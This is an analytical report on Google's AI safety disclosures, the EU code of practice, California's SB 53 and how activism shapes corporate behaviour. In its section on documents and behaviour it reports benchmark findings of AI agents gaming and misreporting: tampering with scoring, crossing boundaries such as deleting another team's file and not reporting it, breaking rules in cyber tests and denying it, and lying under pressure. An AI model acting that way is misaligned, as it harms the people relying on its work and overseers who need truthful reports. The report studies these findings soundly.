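Both ratings mainly reward publication. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also can't easily distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that keeps good practices to itself. A careful company that publishes little could therefore score lower than a careless one with an impressive report, at least until something went wrong at the careless company.

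Cooperation with the raters also affects the results. Google answered the institute's survey in 2026, while xAI failed to do so for the first time. Answering the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, so a company that doesn't answer loses credit both for not answering and for the missing evidence. This probably contributed to xAI's fall from a D to an F, but the experts also cited the mass production of sexual images with Grok, some of them of minors.

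Google and six other companies wrote their own reports for the transparency index, which let them disclose information they had never published. Anthropic did not write one, so the researchers assembled its report from public sources. Stanford CRFM's summary of the results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), notes that the share of companies willing to write a report fell from 74 to 30 percent in a year. Scores rose by almost ten points on average after companies responded to their first drafts. Google is only five points apart from Anthropic and six from OpenAI, so a more thorough response from any of the three could plausibly have changed their order.

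Changes over time are even harder to interpret. Only 9 of the 100 transparency indicators stayed the same from 2024 to 2025, and 55 were entirely new. The researchers also made several indicators stricter, for instance by no longer giving credit for a vague description of what a model can do. Google's loss of six points is therefore poor evidence that it became more secretive. A fairer comparison is with other companies assessed on the same new indicators, and Google lost much less than OpenAI or Meta. The safety index changed less, keeping 35 of its 37 indicators from the previous edition. The two new ones cover safety incidents and military use, both subjects on which large companies are open to criticism.

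Neither rating is a good test of compliance with the promises Google made to governments. The safety index has an indicator for the Seoul commitments, but by its definition it is about developing a safety framework. A company could satisfy it and still publish its test results late or refuse to say whether a government had tested its model. Three of the transparency indicators come closer to the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro:

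- whether the developer tested the model's risks before release and disclosed the results at the same time
- whether it disclosed which outside bodies evaluated the model before release
- whether it disclosed whom it had hired to evaluate risks

A company's answers to these three questions would be more useful to a critic of Google than the company's total score. But the questions make up three percent of that total, so a company could fail all three and hardly move in the ranking.

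### Good documents and bad behaviour

A company can write a thorough report on a model that behaves badly. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety described an early example from late 2025 in its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. It ran leading models through six tests of risky behaviour, such as lying under pressure, giving in to jailbreaks and causing harm in text-based games. Gemini 3 Pro came ninth, although Google had just published its most detailed safety report up to then. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released a week later, came first.

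Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, has more recent results. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each model works through 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

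| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

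Google's results don't all fall between those of Anthropic and xAI, as would be expected if better documentation went with better behaviour. Neon and Hydrogen fit that pattern, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often than Grok 4.7 and almost eight times as often as Neon. The documents don't indicate this difference between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Neon. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash, by far the worse behaved of the two, had a card in Google's index in late November.

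OpenAI's excellent result also calls for some caution because OpenAI had worked with Gray Swan, using its platform to test GPT-5, though Gray Swan publishes a policy on its independence. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in its own cyber tests, where models look for a hidden piece of text within set rules. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, three earlier OpenAI models broke the rules in 11 to 14 percent of 475 runs each, and Claude 4.7 Opus did so in 9 percent. Most of the models would not admit it afterwards. The article gives no rate for a Google model, so these tests can't be used to rank Google, but they show that companies with fuller safety reports have the same problem.

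Documentation is still useful. Someone choosing an agent to work unsupervised would want to know that one model cheats in most runs and another in one run out of twelve. The developer is best placed to report this on launch day, months before an outside company measures it. But the critics of 2025 asked Google for reports, and a company can provide all of them without making its models behave better.

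### Why the critics chose Google

PauseAI UK said it targeted Google DeepMind because the company is based in London. That is a sensible reason for a British group that was recruiting British legislators, who can summon, embarrass or regulate a company in London more easily than one in San Francisco. The reason is unrelated to whether Google behaved worse than other AI companies.

The commentator who doubted that Google had broken its word also objected to the campaign's focus on Google. He thought Google was at worst the third-best company at publishing safety test results, and that Meta and xAI were far worse. The later grades support his ranking. Targeting the third-best company can also create a bad incentive, because a thin report draws a letter from some 60 parliamentarians, while a company that publishes almost nothing is mentioned only briefly near the end of a news article.

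Supporters of the letter gave two further reasons. The first was that Google had a fairly good reputation for safety and few people knew about its lapse, whereas Meta and xAI already had poor reputations. The letter therefore gave the public new information, and Google had more to lose by ignoring it. The second was that Google was technically ahead of both companies, so a missing report on its best model mattered more. This second argument is stronger for Meta than for xAI, which claimed state-of-the-art results for Grok 4 on several difficult benchmarks.

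The objection is also weaker than it seems, because Google made its promises itself, and a better record than xAI's doesn't excuse four months of silence about whether a government had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the letter would have been fairer, and probably more persuasive, if PauseAI UK had published the delays of all the leading companies with it. Readers would have seen that OpenAI had been just as late in February but had since released GPT-5 with a safety report on the same day. The GPT-5 example would have made it harder for Google to argue that prompt publication was too much to ask.

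## Whether criticism, law or Google's own schedule caused the change

OpenAI and Google moved to same-day safety reports in the same year, so the cause may have affected the whole industry. Besides criticism, the plausible causes are new laws, plans Google had already made, and models that had become dangerous enough to need more testing. Each should have left a different pattern.

| Explanation | When the changes should come | What should change |
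|---|---|---|
| Public criticism | Soon after a complaint | What the critics asked for, even where no law requires it |
| New laws | Around the dates when legal duties begin | What the law lists, often in the law's own words |
| Google's own schedule | When Google had said they would | What Google had already planned to publish |
| More dangerous models | When a model nears a critical capability level (CCL) | More detail on the danger that has grown |

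More than one of these causes can apply to the same document. For instance, Google might have written what it did in a report because of a law, and made the report public because of criticism.

### The schedule of April 2025

More than four months before the parliamentarians' letter, Google DeepMind announced in the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro that it would publish a technical report once the 2.5 models were generally available. It also planned to publish separate reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences", including one soon.

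Google's schedule accounts for the severe-risk results of 28 April and the technical report of June, so neither can be credited to the letter. The press questions of early April may have prompted Google to announce the schedule, but probably didn't prompt the work. Google would have struggled to design, run and write up tests in four risk areas in the 26 days between its first statement to Fortune and the April update.

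The schedule explains much less of what Google did from August onwards. Google had planned to publish the dangerous-capability reports at regular intervals rather than at launches, and it had removed that promise from the card by 9 May. The FSF report on Gemini 3 Pro might be one of these reports, published late, but the schedule did not require Google to publish it on launch day.

Google had also changed when it tests its models. In May, Google DeepMind wrote that it tested "at a regular cadence and on exceptional capability jumps", so a model launched between two rounds might have had no severe-risk results of its own to publish. By November, it described a risk assessment for the first external deployment of every new frontier model. Testing each new model for its launch makes results available that day, so whatever caused this change probably also contributed a lot to the same-day reports.

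### The European code of practice

The most likely cause is the European Union's AI Act, which places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models. A voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts, gives companies a way to show that they comply. The duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models already on the market got two years, according to a Commission notice reposted by Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, as *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

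Google announced on 30 July 2025 that it would sign, and Kroet (2025) lists it among the first 26 signatories. Google warned in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that slower approvals or "requirements that expose trade secrets" could hold back AI in Europe. But it accepted every measure in the code, as MLex noted in *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025). The Commission had explained in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that, for signatories, it would focus its enforcement on whether they followed the code.

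The relevant part is the chapter on safety and security, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it places a model on the market. By then it must also give the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, a report that includes:

- why the risks are acceptable, and what could make that judgment wrong
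- the results of the relevant tests, how the company ran and scored them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each
- whether outside evaluators influenced the decision to go ahead, and why the company chose them

Much of this appears in the Gemini 3 Pro report, some of it in nearly the same words.

| In the code | In the Gemini 3 Pro report |
|---|---|
| "Systemic risk acceptance criteria" | Google found the model acceptable to deploy under its "risk acceptance criteria" |
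| A safety margin for uncertainty in the assessment | A "safety margin" for the limits of Google's threat modelling and tests |
| The model's "capabilities, propensities, and affordances" | The same three nouns in the same order |
| The reasons for choosing outside evaluators | Google chose them for their expertise and experience |
| Whether people can still read the model's written reasoning | An addendum in which 99.98 percent of transcripts appeared comprehensible |

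In May, Google had called a similar allowance for error a "safety buffer". The most telling phrase is in the passage on outside testers, where Google considers whether they had found deficiencies in its "systemic risk assessment and mitigation processes". Google usually writes about "severe" risks, so its use of the code's term, "systemic risk", suggests that it wrote at least this passage with the AI Office in mind.

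The code may also explain why Google began to report on harmful manipulation. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) lists this as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. Google added it to its framework in September 2025, two months after the final code. Meta, which Kroet (2025) described as the only American tech giant to refuse to sign, still left out manipulation tests in 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers. But two companies are a very small sample, and Google's researchers had been studying manipulation since at least 2024.

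Shared wording also may not show that the code influenced Google. Google commented on drafts of the code, and the drafters took input from developers, so some of the common language may have come from the companies. The change from "buffer" to "margin" and the single appearance of "systemic risk" are harder to explain that way.

However, the code doesn't explain why Google published so much. The full report goes to the AI Office, and a company must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Google could have read that narrowly and published a page or two, but it published 25. The code made publishing less work, since Google had to write most of the material anyway, but releasing it was still Google's choice.

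Google also published the first same-day card a day before the duties began, when it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August 2025. Deep Think might not have counted as a new model even a day later, because the Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes, treat later development from the same large training run as part of the original model. No law therefore required Google to publish that card on launch day, though the company may have been practising for later launches.

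### California and Washington

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires a large developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far third-party evaluators were involved. A model card can serve as the report.

The law would have made it much harder for Google to release Gemini 2.5 Pro as it did. Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, whatever it calls the release. The law makes an exception for access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, and Google could have cited its wish for user feedback. But it would have been hard to argue that a free release to hundreds of millions of people was mainly an evaluation.

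For the models it covers, SB 53 therefore gives the parliamentarians most of what they wanted on the definition of deployment and on deadlines. It gives them less on testers, since a company need not provide names or dates. The law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and outsiders can't easily tell which Gemini models it covers because Google's cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro don't give the number of training operations. Embarrassment would hurt Google more than the maximum fine, which legislators cut from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

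SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025), too late to require the same-day reports on Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro. However, Google knew of the law when it released Gemini 3 Pro, seven weeks after the governor signed the bill.

Google's record since January is mixed evidence of legal pressure. In February it published only a summary of its severe-risk tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is all that California requires. But the model card doesn't mention outside evaluators, although the law's disclosure rules cover their involvement. Google may have used none, or the model may have been below the law's computing threshold.

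The later models are stronger evidence against the legal explanation. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to its announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. If the law were the main cause, Google should have published most promptly after that date. But its account of Gemini 4 Argon came 13 days after the first restricted release, and its index still had no card for Gemini 4 Neon five days after that model came out.

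Google may still have complied. The European code allows up to 15 business days for the full report if the AI Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith and gets an interim report at once. Argon's report came nine business days after the release. California allows no such delay, but Google may have posted a short summary elsewhere on launch day. If it didn't, and the models were above the threshold, Google missed a legal deadline, and the law influenced it less than the Gemini 3 Pro report suggests.

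A US executive order in June 2026 came too late to have caused the improvements of 2025. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks. A company that saw this would have good reason to cooperate. The framework could lead to earlier government testing of Gemini, which the critics wanted, but it does not address what the public can read.

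### Whether the reports grew with the danger

Google clearly did more testing because its models became more capable. After Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the cyber alert threshold, Google DeepMind repeated some of its hacking tests on the version released in May, but not its tests in the other three areas. It later retired several older cyber tests because they no longer revealed much, and commissioned harder ones. These steps are sensible when a model is getting better at hacking, and Google would probably have taken them without any critics or laws.

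But Google did not consistently publish more about more dangerous models. When it released Gemini 2.5 Pro with no safety results, the model had already reached the threshold or was capable of reaching it. Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro, but Google gave far less space to 3.1 Pro's severe-risk results.

Google doesn't give more space within each report to the greater dangers either. The Gemini 3 Pro report gives about as much room to manipulation, where the results were far below the threshold, as to hacking, where the model had crossed it. The Argon report has about twice as many pages on manipulation as on cyber attacks, although Google gave the model first to cybersecurity specialists. This is closer to how a developer would write for a regulator with a fixed list of risks, covering every item on it.

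Deep Think is the best evidence that Google published safety documentation sooner because its models had become more dangerous. Deep Think might have reached a critical capability level (CCL), and releasing it without explaining that would have been reckless. Google might therefore have published its model card on launch day even if nobody had complained about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### What criticism explains better

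Google's decision to name its testers is the clearest sign that criticism worked. Google gave TIME three names in reply to the letter and published them itself less than three months later, when it launched Gemini 3. They appear again in Google's *Progress Report* (2026). The European code requires a company to explain its choice of evaluators to the AI Office but not to the public. California's law doesn't require names and was not yet in force. Google's schedule didn't mention testers, and a company can have a more dangerous model tested without naming who tested it.

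Google may also have named its testers to match OpenAI, which had named nine testers of GPT-5 in August 2025, or for the publicity. The *Progress Report* names them in a passage that presents Gemini 3 as Google's "most secure model yet", but the safety report containing their findings leaves the names out. If Google had only wanted to satisfy its critics, it would have put the names next to the findings. However, Google could have gained the same publicity by naming testers in March 2025 and didn't, so the criticism probably caused the change.

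The cause of the move to same-day reports is less clear. The letter can't have caused it, because Google published the Deep Think card four weeks earlier. The press coverage in April, the protest in June and the final text of the European code in July all came early enough, so the dates don't show whether criticism or law caused the change. Comparing Google with OpenAI doesn't help, because OpenAI made the same change in the same months after similar complaints and signed the same code.

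In its card of 9 May, before the code, Google wrote that it would "prioritize sharing this information promptly", a phrase that isn't in the April version. Google added it three weeks after critics complained that the first card was late. It looks like an answer to them, though it is only a small clue.

Criticism probably also had some influence on how much Google made public. The European rules gave it a reason to write a long report on Gemini 3 Pro but allowed it to keep most of the report private. Google had spent the spring and summer answering accusations of secrecy, so it had an obvious reason to publish more than the rules required. Withholding most of the report would also have made it look bad beside its main rivals, Anthropic and OpenAI, which were publishing long system cards.

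Google mentions none of this in its own explanations. According to the *Progress Report*, the revised framework behind Gemini 3 reflected "lessons from previous versions and the latest industry best practices". The lessons could include the trouble over Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the mention of best practices could reflect SB 53, which requires developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", but the wording is too vague to establish either. Companies rarely credit campaigners who accuse them of breaking their word, so Google's silence is only weak evidence that the critics had no influence.

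### Whether criticism worked through the laws

Critics could have changed Google's behaviour indirectly, by persuading legislators to act. However, the complaints about Gemini 2.5 Pro are very unlikely to have shaped most of the European code, because they began in April 2025, after the third draft. The first draft already called for independent experts to test the riskiest models before deployment, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), completed by March, included a standard form for documenting models. The complaints might have affected the last round of drafting, but the weak wording on publication in the final text suggests that they didn't affect it much.

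California is a better candidate. The bill dates from 7 January 2025, according to Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), but legislators added its publication requirements only that summer. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* attributes these requirements to an expert report commissioned by the governor and released in June, two months after the complaints about Google began. In the final law, the California Legislature found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient", which is close to what critics had said about Google, OpenAI and Meta.

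Thomas Woodside, who had criticised Google's first model card in April, co-founded the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's three sponsors. The Gemini 2.5 Pro release would have given him a recent example to show legislators. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named no company when it complained that model cards "vary widely in detail and depth". It said the bill was inspired by an earlier Californian bill, the EU's AI Act and the expert report. Google's lapse may have helped the bill's supporters, but the bill would probably have passed without it.

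An earlier version of the bill would also have required independent audits from 2030, which the critics wanted, but legislators removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns. Readers of a Californian transparency report therefore still depend on the company's own account of its tests.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Google's internal records could show much more about the cause than the public dates do. The company has a Launch Review forum that approves model releases, according to the *Progress Report*. If the forum made published safety results a condition of launch, its minutes should show when, and what reasons staff gave. A decision in late April 2025 would suggest that criticism caused the change, while one in July, with the code attached, would suggest that Europe's rules did.

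Drafts of the Gemini 3 Pro report would be almost as useful. If Google's staff built the report from the code's list of contents, the law shaped it, but if an outline in the same form already existed in March 2025, Google's own plans explain more of the result. Emails about the testers' names would show whether Google, the testers or the press office wanted the names published, and whether anyone mentioned the letter.

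The AI Office should have the full report on Gemini 3 Pro, and comparing it with the public version would show what Google chose to publish beyond the required minimum and what it held back. The office has to protect commercial secrets, but it could publish a list of the sections that differ without revealing their contents.

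## What the incentives of a diversified company predict

A company with many other businesses might ignore complaints about one safety report, because the money at stake is small compared with its other earnings. It might also be especially careful, because a scandal over one product can damage the rest. Choosing between these arguments requires some idea of how much Google stood to gain or lose by answering its critics, which outsiders can only estimate until the company's internal records become public.

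### Where Alphabet's money comes from

Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of $127.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the figures for each line of business. "Other Google services" below covers everything in Google Services except advertising, mainly subscriptions, app sales and devices.

| Line of business | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Share of 2026 revenue |
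|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | $74.2bn | $82.0bn | 64% |
| Other Google services | $12.9bn | $14.3bn | 11% |
| Google Cloud | $15.2bn | $30.7bn | 24% |
| Other Bets (newer ventures) | $0.3bn | $0.4bn | 0.3% |

Nearly two thirds of Alphabet's revenue comes from advertisers. They pay for attention and clicks, and few of them have any reason to care whether Google released Gemini with a report on its hacking capabilities. Gemini subscribers may care a little more, but Alphabet doesn't report Gemini revenue separately, so outsiders can't tell how much they pay.

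Google Cloud is the most exposed, because it sells Gemini to other businesses. It also sells storage, office software and computing power, which customers could keep buying even if they distrusted Gemini. The revenue that depends directly on a reputation for AI safety is therefore an unknown part of a quarter of the total.

Losing the trust of business customers would probably hurt Google more now than when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Alphabet relies more on Cloud. Advertising brought in more than 70 percent of revenue in 2025, according to *Risk Factors*, a copy of the warnings to investors in Alphabet's annual report. But Cloud's share of revenue rose from 15 to 24 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts Cloud's operating income at $11.1 billion, three times what it was a year earlier and 27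 percent of Alphabet's total.

Alphabet also owns part of a competitor, Anthropic. According to 凤凰网, Alphabet made $99 billion in the second quarter of 2026 on its shares in other companies, including SpaceX and Anthropic, and lost $8.7 billion on such shares in the third. If a customer leaves Gemini because Anthropic seems more careful, Alphabet recovers a little of the loss as a shareholder.

### A simple model of the loss

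A company's expected loss from criticism can be written as a product of three quantities:

expected loss = chance that the criticism spreads × value exposed × share of that value lost

The value exposed is the part of the company's value that depends on customers, staff or investors who might react to the criticism. The numbers below are invented to show how the formula works.

| | Specialist AI lab | Conglomerate |
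|---|---|---|
| Total value | 100 | 3,000 |
| Share of value exposed | 50% | 5% |
| Value exposed | 50 | 150 |
| Loss if 1% of the exposed value goes | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| That loss as a share of total value | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Expected loss if the criticism has a 20% chance of spreading | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The conglomerate loses three times as much money as the lab, but a tenth as large a share of its total value. It should be more responsive than the lab if its managers focus on the amount lost, and less responsive if they focus on the share.

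Managers who want to maximise the company's value should compare the expected loss with the cost of preventing it. Suppose a full safety report costs 0.2 in staff time at either company and removes the risk. The report is worth writing for the conglomerate, which would avoid an expected loss of 0.3, but not for the lab, which would avoid only 0.1. On this reasoning, large companies should publish the best reports because they spread a fixed cost over a bigger business.

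The result changes if the main cost is delay, because a week's wait costs more when the product earns more. If the delay costs each company 0.2 percent of its exposed value, the lab loses 0.1 and the conglomerate loses 0.3. These losses equal what each expects to lose from the criticism, so size makes no difference.

Managers also have limited time, which is the best reason to look at percentages. A chief executive who could lose 0.05 percent of the company over a thin report has larger problems, while for the head of the specialist lab the same complaint might be among the month's most urgent. However, the head of the conglomerate's AI division would lose 1.5 out of 150, or 1 percent of the business that division runs, which matches the percentage of exposed value the lab would lose.

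It therefore matters who decides how Google responds to criticism. A forum inside Google DeepMind approves model releases. Google says that an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board, complements the forums that review individual launches. If the people closest to Gemini decide what goes into a model card, they should respond to criticism much as a specialist lab would. A promise that binds the whole company is more likely to need approval from executives and lawyers for whom Gemini is one concern among many. We would then expect Google to improve its documents without making firmer promises.

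The formula treats the chance that criticism spreads as fixed, but a company can influence it. A prompt denial takes almost no effort and may persuade some journalists that the story is disputed. It can also prolong the coverage, especially if the company later has to admit something, as Google did about the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

### Forces the model leaves out

Criticism can spread beyond the exposed part of the business. In the invented example, if there is also a 1 percent chance of the scandal costing the conglomerate 1 percent of its other 2,850 in value, its expected loss rises by 0.285, nearly doubling. The lab has much less to lose in this way.

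Alphabet acknowledges this risk. Its *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) for the second quarter warned investors that new products, including those with AI, raise ethical and legal challenges that "could harm our brands and demand for our products and services". Companies include many such warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one doesn't show that executives are very worried about it. The third-quarter filing is more specific. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, it warns that Google's AI agents have sometimes done things in testing that nobody asked them to do. Alphabet may state such risks plainly because shareholders can sue over a risk the company hid from them.

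Google also deals with many regulators at once. Rijo found that the same filing records a $5.2 billion payment of a European fine over the Android operating system and a $1.0 billion charge for two fines under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which Google has appealed. The $1 million maximum fine in California's AI law is trivial by comparison. But a company in so many disputes has good reason not to give officials another cause for complaint, and equally good reason not to admit in writing that it broke a promise.

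Business customers give Google a reason to write fuller safety documents. Alphabet notes that it must comply with extra rules when it sells to banks, hospitals and public bodies, and that governments may audit it. Such customers often have to justify their choice of supplier, and a safety report helps them do that. But a large customer can ask for the information privately under contract, so Google could satisfy that customer without publishing anything.

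A specialist lab may have to persuade investors that it can build powerful AI safely, but Google has had less need to do so. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Alphabet raised $84.8 billion by selling equity in June 2026, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway. Those investors were buying a share in search, cloud computing and YouTube as well as in Gemini.

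However, Alphabet no longer pays for everything from its own cash. It spent $51.4 billion on capital projects in the third quarter, and $9.1 billion more cash left the company than came in. It has also set up a programme to sell up to $40 billion of shares over time. If investors came to see poor safety practice as a financial risk, they would now have more influence than when Google could fund its AI work from advertising profits.

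For now, investors seem to care much more about growth than about safety documentation. Gerut reports that Alphabet's shares fell by more than 11 percent after the October results, wiping out over $280 billion in market value. Search revenue had grown by 12 percent, when analysts expected 15, and some investors feared that AI was taking business away from search. A missing model card seems very unlikely to have such an effect. A manager who compares the two risks will want to release the next Gemini model quickly.

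A staff shortage can't explain a late report at Google, which can afford to hire more testers and writers. Its 22-day delay was no shorter than OpenAI's. People who understand both the model and the risks may be scarce even at Google, but the company decides what they work on, so if a report is late because nobody had time to write it, it gave other work a higher priority.

### A safety-minded laboratory inside a product company

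Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014. DeepMind's founders had worried about the dangers of advanced AI from the beginning, and as part of the sale they asked Google to set up an ethics board and keep their technology out of military use. For years DeepMind's work was somewhat separate from Google's products. It published scientific papers, taught computers to play Go, and tried without success to negotiate more legal independence.

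That distance largely disappeared in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis. Google gave the new division the job of building Gemini, and in late 2024 the division also took over the Gemini app team. Google DeepMind therefore writes the Frontier Safety Framework and also has to keep up with ChatGPT.

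This arrangement can work in the critics' favour. Researchers who joined to make AI safe want to publish their tests, partly because other specialists will judge them by their work. When outsiders complain about a thin model card, these researchers can cite the complaint in internal arguments. A manager who refused them a 25-page report in March might have agreed to one by November.

Before the merger, a safety team at DeepMind could criticise a Google product from some distance, but now it would be criticising its own division's most important project. A late safety report can embarrass researchers, but that does not give them the power to delay the launch. DeepMind's history is therefore a reason to expect good safety testing, but a weaker reason to expect the results on time.

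### What research on activism has found

In 2007 the economists David Baron and Daniel Diermeier modelled an activist campaign against a company as a demand backed by a threat of harm if the company refuses and a promised reward if it complies. The activist chooses a target that seems likely to give in, and a company can try to avoid being chosen by improving its practices early or by building a reputation for resisting.

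On this theory, PauseAI UK was in a weak position. It could threaten Google with bad publicity, but because it ultimately wanted a moratorium, it had little to offer in return. Google had more reason to satisfy journalists and legislators, who might then have stopped complaining.

Baron extended the argument in *Self‐Regulation and the Market for Activism* (2016). Some companies are too difficult to attack directly or have little to fear from a campaign, so activists target their suppliers and distributors instead. Other companies regulate themselves to avoid being targeted. Google fits both descriptions to some extent, since few people will stop using its search engine because of a model card, and it had adopted a safety framework before anyone campaigned about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

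A radical group can also help a moderate one. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, which Baron wrote with Margaret Neale and Hayagreeva Rao, describes how pressure from the Rainforest Action Network made Greenpeace a more attractive partner for the office supplier Staples. PauseAI may have made UK AISI more attractive to Google in the same way. Google signed a new agreement with the institute less than four months after the letter, but the two had worked together since 2023, and the agreement may have been under discussion well before the campaign.

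In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, King (2008) used newspaper reports of American boycotts from 1990 to 2005 to study why some companies concede and others don't. King found that boycotts were more likely to work if they got a lot of media attention, and especially if the target's reputation or sales had already fallen.

Most companies probably respond to bad publicity rather than lost sales. King told Kellogg Insight for *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?* that people who believed they had joined a boycott bought the same things as people who opposed it. The companies gave way because of the publicity. This suggests that PauseAI needed newspapers to keep writing about Google, rather than users to abandon Gemini. Most newspapers had stopped after the first few days of September 2025.

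In later comments reported by Northwestern University, King wondered whether campaigns had become so common that a company might do better to "wait it out". Waiting would probably have worked for Google, since the letter seems to have led to no debate in Parliament.

*Keeping up Appearances* (2013), by Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Brayden King, is the study closest to Google's case. It covers 221 boycotts that activists announced against American public companies between 1990 and 2005. McDonnell and King counted the press releases in which each company advertised its good works, such as disaster relief or environmental programmes, in the six months before and after the announcement. The average rose from 2.4 to 3.4, while the number of other press releases hardly changed.

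Companies might have been publicising more good works in those years anyway, so the researchers also compared the boycotted companies with others that had not been boycotted, matched by size, reputation and earlier press releases. The increase remained significant. It was larger when the boycott received more coverage and when the company had a better reputation. But well-regarded companies that had already publicised many good works responded less, perhaps because they felt their reputation would protect them.

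McDonnell and King argue that answering an accusation directly gives it credibility, so companies prefer to surround it with better news. None of the press releases after a boycott mentioned the boycott. Google's *Progress Report* follows this pattern. It presents the outside testers of Gemini 3 as a strength without mentioning earlier complaints about a lack of outside testers.

Google's case differs from those in the study in important ways. Most of the companies studied faced boycotts over matters such as labour or the environment and could respond by announcing a donation, whereas Google changed the documents that people had complained about. The study also measures what companies announced rather than what they did, and a company can issue more press releases about its charity without giving more money. Georgetown University's *Boycotts Convince Highly Reputable Companies to Increase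 Giving* blurs this distinction by reporting that companies increased their philanthropy by up to 30 percent.

Defensive gestures can nevertheless lead to real change. *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* (McDonnell, King and Soule, 2015) followed 300 large American companies from 1993 to 2009. The more often activists targeted a company, the more likely it was to start publishing a social responsibility report or to set up a board committee on the subject. Companies that had taken these steps were later more receptive to shareholders' proposals on social issues, measured by whether they fought, allowed or accepted them.

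The researchers argue that a report gives critics facts to use, and a committee gives someone inside the company the job of listening. Their example is Nike, which resisted complaints about sweatshops for years, then adopted both in 2001 and later accepted nearly every such proposal. Nike changed under continued pressure, so the case doesn't show how much the report and the committee achieved by themselves.

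FSF reports could work the same way. Google published Gemini 3 Pro's scores on 13 simulated cyber attacks in November 2025, which allowed readers to complain when the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro left out the equivalent scores. But McDonnell and colleagues also suggest that receptive companies may attract more demands and then become less open. Google might conclude that publishing a score for one model obliges it to publish that score for the next.

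Activists can also hurt a company through politicians. *Blacklisted Benefactors*, a study by McDonnell and Timothy Werner, found that American politicians returned more of a company's campaign contributions after a boycott. Corporations and Health's *Blacklisted Businesses* summarises a later version, which also found that government contracts and invitations to testify in Congress declined. Google sells to governments and lobbies them, so a campaign that persuades legislators should worry it more than one that persuades only its users. The letter gained 36 signatories at Westminster, but ministers showed no sign of avoiding Google.

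These findings all come from older campaigns, mostly boycotts by American groups. Boycott organisers ask millions of customers to act, whereas PauseAI organised one demonstration and one letter. The findings are a guide to how companies tend to behave, but many exceptions are possible.

### Four predictions and how they did

Together, the accounts, the model and the research suggest four things about how a company like Google will behave:

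- It will deny wrongdoing and improve its documents without crediting the critics.
- It will pay more attention to governments than to campaigners.
- It will write full reports for its most important models and thin ones for the rest.
- It will not bind itself to a timetable.

The prediction about denial fits well. Google rejected the accusation in April and again in August 2025, while publishing fuller safety documents more promptly over the year. It didn't hide the improvements, and it prominently named the testers when it launched Gemini 3, but it never credited the critics.

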